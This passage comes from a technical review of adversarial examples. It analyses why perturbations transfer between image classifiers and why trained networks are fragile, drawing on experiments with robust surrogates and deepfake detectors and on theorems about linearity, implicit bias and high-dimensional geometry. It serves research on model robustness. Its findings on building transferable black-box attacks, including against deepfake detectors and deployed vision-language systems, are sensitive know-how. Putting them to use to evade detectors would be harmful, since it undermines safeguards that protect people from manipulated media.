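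Demontis and colleagues tested these factors with logistic regression, support vector machines, ridge regression, random forests and neural networks. They varied the models' complexity through the training settings and tested them on handwritten digit recognition, Android malware detection and face recognition. Every attack used its full budget. Victims with larger gradients were easier to fool, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the victim's, and simpler models usually made better surrogates. The same factors mattered for poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input.

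These experiments support the formula, but they do not separate the contribution of each factor, because stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, can make a model's gradients smaller and also make its loss less variable. The models were also small by current standards. For deep networks, *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) reports that the sizes of two models' Jacobians and the cosine similarity between them reliably predict transfer.

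Two networks' gradients might align because the networks learn the same predictive patterns from the data, or because they store features along directions that overlap in similar ways.

### How many directions two models share

The gradient is only one direction. Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fooled the surrogate, then counted how many also fooled the victim.

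The first part of this search can find only a limited number of directions. If k directions are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1. If each direction needs a cosine of at least α to raise the loss enough, then kα² cannot exceed 1, so k is at most 1/α². With α = 0.2, for example, there can be at most 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues proved that one can always construct as many directions as this limit allows if the input has enough dimensions.

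They applied the method to MNIST digits with an L2 budget of 5. For two fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled the surrogate. About 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random perturbations of the same length, drawn from the space that the perpendicular perturbations spanned, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate and only two fooled the victim, although random perturbations from the spanned space fooled the victim 63% of the time.

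These counts depend on the budget. Doubling ε halves the cosine each direction needs, so up to four times as many can succeed. A perturbation of length 5 is also large for an MNIST digit, since spreading it evenly over 784 pixels changes each by 18% of the full brightness range. The experiment shows that two networks can share many adversarial directions when the budget is large, but 25 is not a fixed dimension of the shared space.

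Tramèr and colleagues then measured the distance between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on digits and on malware. From each input, they moved towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards a random input that the model assigned to another class. In all three directions, the surrogate's boundary was usually closer to the victim's boundary than to the input. A perturbation that goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the victim's too. This fits the earlier finding that perturbations transferred more often when the attacker required a more confident wrong answer from the surrogate.

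The gap between the two models' boundaries remained small when the victim was adversarially trained. For two MNIST networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the input, so a perturbation of about 2.3, less than half of the budget, was typically enough to cross both. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary in roughly the same place and had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker. They tested 2017 methods on an easy task, so the result may not hold for the stronger methods that followed.

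The altered 3s and 7s described earlier showed that perturbations don't always transfer. But Tramèr and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting an input along the difference between the average images of two classes fools every linear classifier with a low error rate. The same shift can fool more complex models. An attacker can compute it without a surrogate because it depends only on the data.

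### Robust models as surrogates

Perturbations computed on robust models often transfer better than those computed on standard models, even though robust models are hard to attack directly. The first-order formula allows for this because only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, and adversarial training can change that direction as well as shorten the gradient. Fawkes used this effect by computing its cloaks on adversarially trained feature extractors.

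In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet. Their main transfer experiment used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They generated perturbations for 2,000 images with a momentum attack and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. The first row averages the accuracies they list for the eight victims on unaltered images.

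| Source of the perturbation | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Perturbations made on robust surrogates lower the accuracy of ordinary victims by 52 percentage points, compared with 45 for those made on ordinary surrogates. The gap is much larger against adversarially trained victims, whose accuracy falls by 51 points with robust surrogates and 16 with ordinary ones. Transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models is also asymmetric, as expected if adversarial training makes the victim's gradients smaller.

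The adversarially trained models were only slightly robust. They had trained with a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the attack's budget. Under direct attack, the accuracy of one model, DenseNet121, fell from 63.5% to 33.3% at 2/255 and to 8.1% at 5/255. The low figure of 13.2% is therefore not evidence that transferred perturbations defeated a defence at the perturbation sizes it was built for.

Ordinary surrogates did better than adversarially trained ones in some closely related pairs. Perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for those from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. With EfficientNet-B0 as the surrogate and EfficientNet-B7 as the victim, accuracy fell to 14.4% using the ordinary surrogate and 22.9% using the adversarially trained one. Details of one network can evidently transfer to a victim with a very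 similar design.

Awad and colleagues attribute the general advantage to the features the models use. They mapped which pixels contributed most to DenseNet121's answers. On a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version depended on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version depended more on feather texture and patches of background. Other networks are likely to use the animal's shape too, so a perturbation that disrupts that shape should affect many of them.

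This explanation is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They show individual images, and the team did not measure whether robust surrogates had better gradient alignment with their victims. Adversarial training may also improve transfer by making the surrogate's loss less variable. In addition, the team trained all the robust models itself with the same basic method but used pretrained weights for the ordinary ones, so some of the strong transfer among the robust models may come from their shared training method.

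### Why the pair of models matters

An experiment on deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as genuine or manipulated, separates several kinds of similarity between models. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on either ImageNet classification or face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. The attacker perturbed 2,000 manipulated images within a budget of 8/255. An attack succeeded if the victim had classified the original image as manipulated but classified the perturbed version as genuine.

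They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, three of which suited this task, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that averages its objective over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. On average, both succeeded on more than 99% of images against the detectors they were computed on. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of images and the averaging attack on 19.5%. The averaging attack's higher success rate on other detectors fits the account of smoothing, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

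To isolate each kind of similarity, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that did not, matching them on the other relevant properties. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the surrogate and victim shared that property.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
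| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of training deepfakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Convolutional or transformer family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing a property improved transfer in every case, but which property mattered most depended on the attack. AutoAttack transferred best between detectors of the same design, while the averaging attack depended more on common pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same design may have similar local boundaries, and that networks with different designs may learn similar patterns from common data. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure gradients or internal features and trained each detector only once. The effect of pretraining suggests that many of the earlier vulnerabilities remain after training on deepfakes.

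Low averages can hide how vulnerable a victim model is. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images had at least one perturbation, from a pool of surrogates, that fooled the victim. They excluded surrogates with the victim's exact design and those trained on all of its deepfakes. With both attacks available, the victim could still be fooled on an average of 64.5% of the images.

The figure of 64.5% is an upper bound for an attacker who can find out which perturbation works, for instance by testing them on the victim. It also reflects the number of attempts, since the pool held at least 60 perturbed versions of each image. If 60 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would work on about 95% of images. The figure therefore doesn't show that a typical surrogate shared most of the victims' weaknesses.

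*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing a model with some surrogates whose internal activations resemble its own and some whose activations do not. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, but the deepfake results support using a varied set. They also suggest that one measure of similarity may not be enough, because different attacks exploit different similarities between models.

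Perturbations also transfer to commercial systems whose weights are secret. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 22% to 100% in hundreds of attacks on six deployed systems that interpret images and answer in text.

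## Near-linear behaviour and the solutions that training selects

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers, and that this one cause explains why adversarial perturbations exist and why they transfer across inputs and models. Critics replied that linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile. Theorists have since asked the narrower question of why training produces fragile networks when robust ones exist.

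### The linear argument

The argument has three premises:

- A change of ε in every coordinate can move a linear score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, this is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.
- Neural networks are close to linear near the data.
- Models trained on the same task learn similar weights.

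Suppose ε is 0.007, as for the panda photograph, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. The score can then change by about 0.05 for a digit with 784 pixels, and by 10.5 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values. A nearly linear network is similarly sensitive, so small adversarial perturbations exist for it too. A linear score changes by w·δ whatever the input, so the same δ works on many inputs. If two models have similar weights, a δ aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with the other's, so it transfers between them.

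In support of the second premise, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that engineers choose piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, because they make training easier. Their experiments also supported it. The fast gradient sign method, the best attack on a linear model, gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. When the team moved a handwritten digit along the attack direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. Adversarial inputs therefore fill broad regions. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might instead resemble the rational numbers, which are infinitely rare among the real numbers but lie close to every one of them.

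But deep networks are not linear over the whole budget. On a linear model, ten small steps would work no better than one large step. In the transfer experiments described earlier, ten steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one.

To test the third premise, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to fool a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The radial basis function network responds strongly only near stored patterns and is far from linear. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, the linear classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time.

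A random guess among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time, so both figures are high. However, some digits look alike. A damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so two models could agree on "9" without having similar weights. The 30-percentage-point gap between the shallow models is better evidence, because resemblance between digits affects both models. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transfer.

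They also trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged the outputs. The averaged outputs had an error rate of 91.1% when perturbations were aimed at the whole group, and 87.9% when they were aimed at a single member. The attack depended very little on the quirks of one network, but all twelve had the same design and training data.

### Does dimension make a classifier fragile?

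Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the first premise in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Both the perturbation's effect, w·δ, and the score, w·x, grow with the number of pixels. If they grow at the same rate, the perturbation needed to change the answer is equally visible at any image size.

In one experiment, researchers trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the digits required a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

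How closely the weights match the image determines whether the score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect when pixels are added. With 10,000 pixels and 10,000 weights, all equal to +1 or −1, the score is typically about 100 if their signs are unrelated, because most of the products cancel. Changing each pixel by ε can move the score by 10,000ε, so an ε of 0.01 can bring it to zero. With a million pixels, the score is about 1,000 and an ε of 0.001 is enough. But if the signs agree at 60% of the pixels, the score is 2,000 for the small image and 200,000 for the large one, and bringing either score to zero takes an ε of 0.2.

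Dimension therefore matters when the weights are unrelated to most of the image. Tanay and Griffin added pixels by interpolation, so each new pixel mostly repeats its neighbours and the weights match the image as closely as before. Their experiment refutes the claim that more pixels always make a classifier more fragile, but it does not test added pixels that carry new detail only weakly related to the class.

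They also built a linear classifier that is not fragile. Every image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and the resulting image is visibly between the two classes. This is a counterexample to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

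Tanay and Griffin also objected that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible. They look roughly like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looks like fine noise. The vulnerability of linear classifiers on digits is therefore poor evidence about why deep networks are vulnerable.

### Boundaries tilted away from the class difference

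Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary rather than to linearity. Suppose that each input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes.

The sensible classifier uses the first coordinate alone, and every input is at distance 1 from its boundary. A classifier that uses the score x₁ + 10x₂ does equally well on the data, because 10x₂ is usually within 0.2 of zero. But its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the point (1, 0), and the shortest perturbation is (−0.01, −0.1). This leaves the first coordinate almost unchanged and moves the second ten standard deviations away from the data, into a region where the classifier was never trained to give sensible answers.

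Such a tilt adds few errors on the data because the data vary so little in that direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example in which the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. If the class means differ only along the first direction, the tilt also reduces their distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

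Tanay and Griffin's experiments link tilt to overfitting. They measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the two class means. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees under weak regularisation. The strongly tilted classifiers fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and their weights looked like noise. In the black and white example, they replaced 5% of the images with noise and trained without regularisation. The angle rose to 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations now fooled the classifier. They suggested that deep networks are fragile for a similar reason.

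One of their own results counts against overfitting as the general cause, because it shows that an extremely tilted boundary can still generalise well. When they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the support vector machine became slightly more accurate on new digits, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could now fool it. The rescaling had put enormous weight on directions in which the original digits hardly vary.

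The tilting explanation completes the linear argument more than it replaces it. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 is flat, and its large second weight makes it fragile. Because the boundary is flat, a single perturbation δ moves every member of a class towards it, so the tilting explanation also covers transfer across inputs.

Transfer across models is harder to explain, because if each network tilts its boundary to fit chance patterns in its own training sample, networks trained on separate samples should tilt in different directions. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Jetley and colleagues found that the directions a network relies on most work almost as well for test images as for training images. The tilt would transfer if low-variance directions carried a weak but real class signal that every network learned. This explanation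 is close to the theory of non-robust features.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. Loss gradients would then point along directions in which real images vary, and adversarial examples would stay closer to real images. Feature matching produced visible changes in robust networks, which fits this conjecture but also fits other explanations.

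### Gradient steps on random networks

Several theorems confirm the near-linear account for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x),

where N is the number of hidden units, ψ is a ReLU or a smooth function, each output weight aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. The input has d coordinates and length √d. They proved that, with high probability:

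- the score f(x) is of constant size, however large d is;
- the gradient also has a length of constant size;
- the gradient hardly changes within any distance much shorter than √d.

The step needed to change the sign of the score is roughly the score divided by the length of the gradient, which is a constant. Relative to the input's length, this step is a constant times 1/√d, and 1/√d is about 1/55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The score is small because random weights have no connection with the image, so most of the contributions cancel, as in the example with unrelated signs.

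Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with constants that grow with depth. They also proved that a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function if its depth grows as a power of d. A constant function has no adversarial examples, so some limit on depth is necessary. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that small steps also change the sign for a broader range of activation functions.

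For ReLU units, Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along Σ aᵢwᵢ also works. This direction is the same for every input, so it gives a universal perturbation, up to sign. Each unit is active for about half of all inputs, so the gradient at any input contains about half of the terms in the sum and has a cosine of about 0.7 with the full sum.

The result does not extend to transfer across models. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated sums, with a cosine of only about 1/√d, so whatever the two networks have in common must come from training.

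Bubeck and colleagues presented their theorems as confirming the linearity hypothesis. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that properties of random networks may not survive training. The small score is the most doubtful of these properties, because training pushes the scores of the training images away from zero. If the gradients grow less than the scores, the required step gets longer. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

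### Why training passes over robust solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that resists small perturbations. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards some of them more than others. Theorists call this tendency its implicit bias, and they have mostly used it to explain why networks do well on new data.

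For ReLU networks of the kind studied here, earlier theorems identify the bias. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training moves its weights, apart from their overall scale, towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to: yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here θ contains all the weights, and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training therefore favours networks that reach confident scores with small weights. In a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi and colleagues showed that in a network with a hidden layer, reaching confident scores with small weights can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

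Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for data that form well-separated clusters. Their assumptions are:

- There are k clusters in d dimensions. The centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each coordinate of a data point varies around its centre with a standard deviation of at most 1.
- Every cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes, and each class has at least a share c of the clusters.
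- The training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster, and fewer than a limit that grows faster than any power of d.
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, of any width. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps trains it. Once the average loss has fallen below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, training continues indefinitely, and the theorem describes the limit that the weights approach, apart from their overall scale.

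A robust network exists for these data, with one hidden unit per cluster that responds only to inputs near that cluster's centre. A perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change the network's classification.

The trained network also classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a much shorter perturbation fools it. For an example with label y, this perturbation is

δ = −y · η · Σ yⱼμⱼ,

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, yⱼ is its label, and η is a positive number that sets the length. The length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)). With a fixed share of clusters in each class, this is about √k times shorter than the perturbation that the robust network withstands.

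The direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the same δ, up to its sign, works on almost all inputs and on every network to which training could converge under these assumptions. The theorem thus explains why adversarial perturbations exist and why they transfer across inputs and models. It also supports Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that trained networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, since Σ yⱼμⱼ is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates the clusters.

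A different classifier can avoid this outcome on the same data. Frei and colleagues compare the network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this rule is just as accurate, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d.

An earlier theorem by Vardi and colleagues covered only the training examples and required fewer training examples than input dimensions. In their experiments, the predicted perturbation still changed the label of almost every example when the dataset had many more examples than input dimensions.

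### Averaging class patterns

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, each hidden unit's weights approach a multiple of the average of all the cluster centres in its class, so the units do not learn to tell the clusters apart.

A case with four clusters shows why this is fragile. Put the centres on separate axes, at distance 10 from the origin, with the first two clusters in the positive class and the others in the negative class. An averaging network computes

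f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄),

which is 10 at the first centre, (10, 0, 0, 0). The perturbation (−2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5) has length 5 and brings this score to zero. It does the same at the second centre, and subtracting it does the same at the two negative centres.

A network with one unit per cluster could instead compute

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 5) + ReLU(x₂ − 5) − ReLU(x₃ − 5) − ReLU(x₄ − 5).

After the same perturbation, this network still gives the first centre a positive score. Making the score negative takes a change just beyond (−5, 0, 5, 0), which has length 7.1 and goes halfway to a centre of the other class. The difference grows with the number of clusters:

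| Clusters | Length that brings the averaging network to its boundary | Length that makes the separate-unit network change class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

The averaging network becomes more fragile because an attacker can change every cluster's coordinate slightly, and the network adds up the changes. In the other network, these small changes stay below the thresholds.

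The averaging design also needs much smaller weights, so a preference for small weights favours this fragile network. With 100 clusters, if every centre must receive a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the smallest possible sum of squared weights and thresholds is about 2.8 for the averaging design and about 204 for the design with one unit per cluster.

Li and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, but they trained only the hidden layer. Their proof requires the cluster centres to be exactly perpendicular and the dimension d to be at least on the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If the constant in that condition were 1, a dataset of images with 150,528 colour values each could contain at most three clusters. The condition is probably far stricter than necessary, since their simulation showed the same averaging with ten clusters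 in 3,072 dimensions.

The averaging disappears if the labels distinguish the clusters. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to predict the cluster, each unit learns one cluster centre. Grouping the network's predictions back into two classes gave a classifier that withstood perturbations of length proportional to √d. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that identifies every cluster correctly, although gradient descent does not converge to it.

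They tested the prediction with ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One network learned only two classes, such as odd and even digits. The other learned all ten and combined its scores into the same two classes afterwards. As the L2 budget increased, the networks trained on ten labels stayed more accurate than those trained on two, on both datasets.

The experiment supports the prediction about labels, but finer labels fall far short of making networks robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network described at the start learned ten classes and still had 0% robust accuracy. ImageNet classifiers learn 1,000 classes, and imperceptible perturbations fool them too. If averaging explains their fragility, they must be combining patterns within each class that the labels do not separate.

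### Too few examples for a robust rule

Training can also miss a robust solution when it has too little data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies two classes of Gaussian points centred on μ and −μ. It shows that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one can grow roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the L∞ budget and d is the input dimension.

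Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of a data point has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner who has seen one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A new point then scores about 10,000 on average toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

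Most of each weight is noise, however, and the L1 norm of the weights is about 40,700. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can lower the score by about 20,300, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging 25 examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to 1 and the L1 norm to about 11,700. The attacker can then lower the score by about 5,800, which leaves an average score of 4,200. That is nearly six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is robust to this attack.

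The classifier learned from one example is linear, so a single perturbation works on every input of a class. But the perturbation mostly exploits noise in that one example, so it lowers the score of a second classifier, trained on a different example, by only about 800 out of 10,000. A shortage of data can therefore explain why adversarial perturbations exist and transfer across inputs, but this model predicts almost no transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples.

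In the clustered-data theorem, by contrast, the perturbation works on networks trained on separate samples, and more training data do not remove it, at least up to the theorem's very high limit on the size of the training set. The two explanations therefore predict different results for similar networks trained on ever larger samples.

### From two layers to deep networks

None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on photographs. The results for trained networks apply to networks with one hidden layer and to two classes of data, in clusters that a linear classifier could already separate. The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues also describe only the solution that training eventually approaches, and real training may approach it very slowly. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still called the geometric reasons for the persistence of adversarial examples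 mysterious.

The direction the theorem predicts, Σ yⱼμⱼ, points along the difference between the class means if the two classes have equally many clusters. Tramèr and colleagues showed that shifting inputs along this direction can fool both linear and more complex models. But Tanay and Griffin treat a boundary perpendicular to it as the least fragile one.

These results are compatible because Tanay and Griffin compared only linear classifiers. Among those, a boundary halfway between the class means is as far from the means as possible. But with many perpendicular clusters, the class means lie close together. In the example with 100 clusters, they are 2 apart, while the centres of any two clusters are 14.1 apart. A network with one unit per cluster can use this larger distance, which a linear classifier can't do.

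The difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7 is a recognisable pattern, but the perturbations that fool ImageNet networks usually look like noise. Averaging raw pixel patterns is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks do a more complicated kind of averaging, combining many meaningful local features into a single feature that predicts the class but is easy to disturb.

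They found some evidence for this in a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the final layers. With two labels, the new units aligned about equally with the average feature vectors of all the original classes grouped under their label. With ten labels, each group of units aligned mainly with one class. This shows averaging in features near the output, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers average, or that averaging is why a small change in the pixels can produce a large change in those features.

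The measured transfer rates also suggest that the data do not fully determine the direction. In the clustered-data theorem, one perturbation fools networks of any width, whatever their starting weights. In the deepfake experiment, however, AutoAttack's transfer depended much more on a shared design than on shared training data. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not predict how changing the architecture would alter the direction.

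## Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

If robust solutions exist but training selects fragile ones, a better training method could find the robust ones. Three papers from 2018 instead considered the possibility that, under certain conditions on the data, every classifier has small adversarial perturbations, however it is trained. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, and in some other high-dimensional spaces, any region of non-negligible volume lies close to almost every point.

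### Why a small region is close to almost everything

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and these errors form a cap. A cap is the part of the surface beyond a flat cut, like the area around the North Pole. In three dimensions, this cap begins 0.98 above the center, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. Height above the equator is one such coordinate. Over the whole surface, it roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of about 2.33/√500, or 0.10. Most of the surface is near the equator,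 so if the errors fill this cap, a typical point is about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

An isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate, the average distance from points on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a spherical cap. Lowering the error rate increases this maximum only slowly. Doubling it requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

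### Three results from 2018

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. They proved that the limit just described applies to any classifier's errors on the inner sphere.

In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in spaces of 10 to 90 dimensions.

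Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks with three designs. Whenever errors were common enough to count, they lay about as far from typical points as the theorem allows. The very accurate network fell somewhat short of the limit, which would be an average distance of about 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million.

This theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such results from limits that hold for every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits of the more general kind for classes spread over a sphere or over the cube of all possible images. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With a probability of at least

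1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image of that class is either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer. U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. The proof works because the inputs that receive other answers fill at least half of the cube, and almost every point of the cube is near any region that large. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. Two random images of CIFAR-10's size are typically 22.6 apart.

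*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a generator produces each image from a code, a list of d normally distributed random numbers. If moving the code by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L, and no class holds more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least 83% of images have a perturbation of length 2L or less that changes the predicted class. The codes have length of about √d. If the images are about as long as their codes and L is 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

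These results all require the data, or the latent codes that generate them, to be spread out through many dimensions. The set of inputs the attacker tries to reach, either the model's errors or the inputs that receive other answers, must also be large enough. The distance used to limit the attacker must suit the space in which the data or codes are spread out.

### Natural images are not spread out

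The cube theorem becomes uninformative when a class is even slightly confined. A perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, and at that length the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about two billion. Density multiplies across dimensions, so if just 31 of the 3,072 colour values always stayed in the lower half of their range and the rest were evenly spread, U would be 2³¹, which is already too large. Real photographs are far more confined than this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

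Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that images may lie on a low-dimensional set with no volume, for which U is infinite. They replied that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the set, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. U is then finite but still enormous. For a flat 20-dimensional set and noise of up to 8/255, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for perturbations with an L2 length of about 37, which is more than the distance between two random images.

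The same paper proves that enlarging MNIST digits does not reduce the best possible classifier's robustness relative to the size of the image. Tanay and Griffin found the same for a linear classifier. The spread of the data may matter more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have nearly the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as how hard the classes are to tell apart.

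In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) tested the premise directly on image collections. They searched among half-spaces (the set of points on one side of a flat boundary) for one that contains about 5% of the images and has as few others as possible within the perturbation budget of its boundary. On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where theory gives the right answer, their method came within half a percentage point of it.

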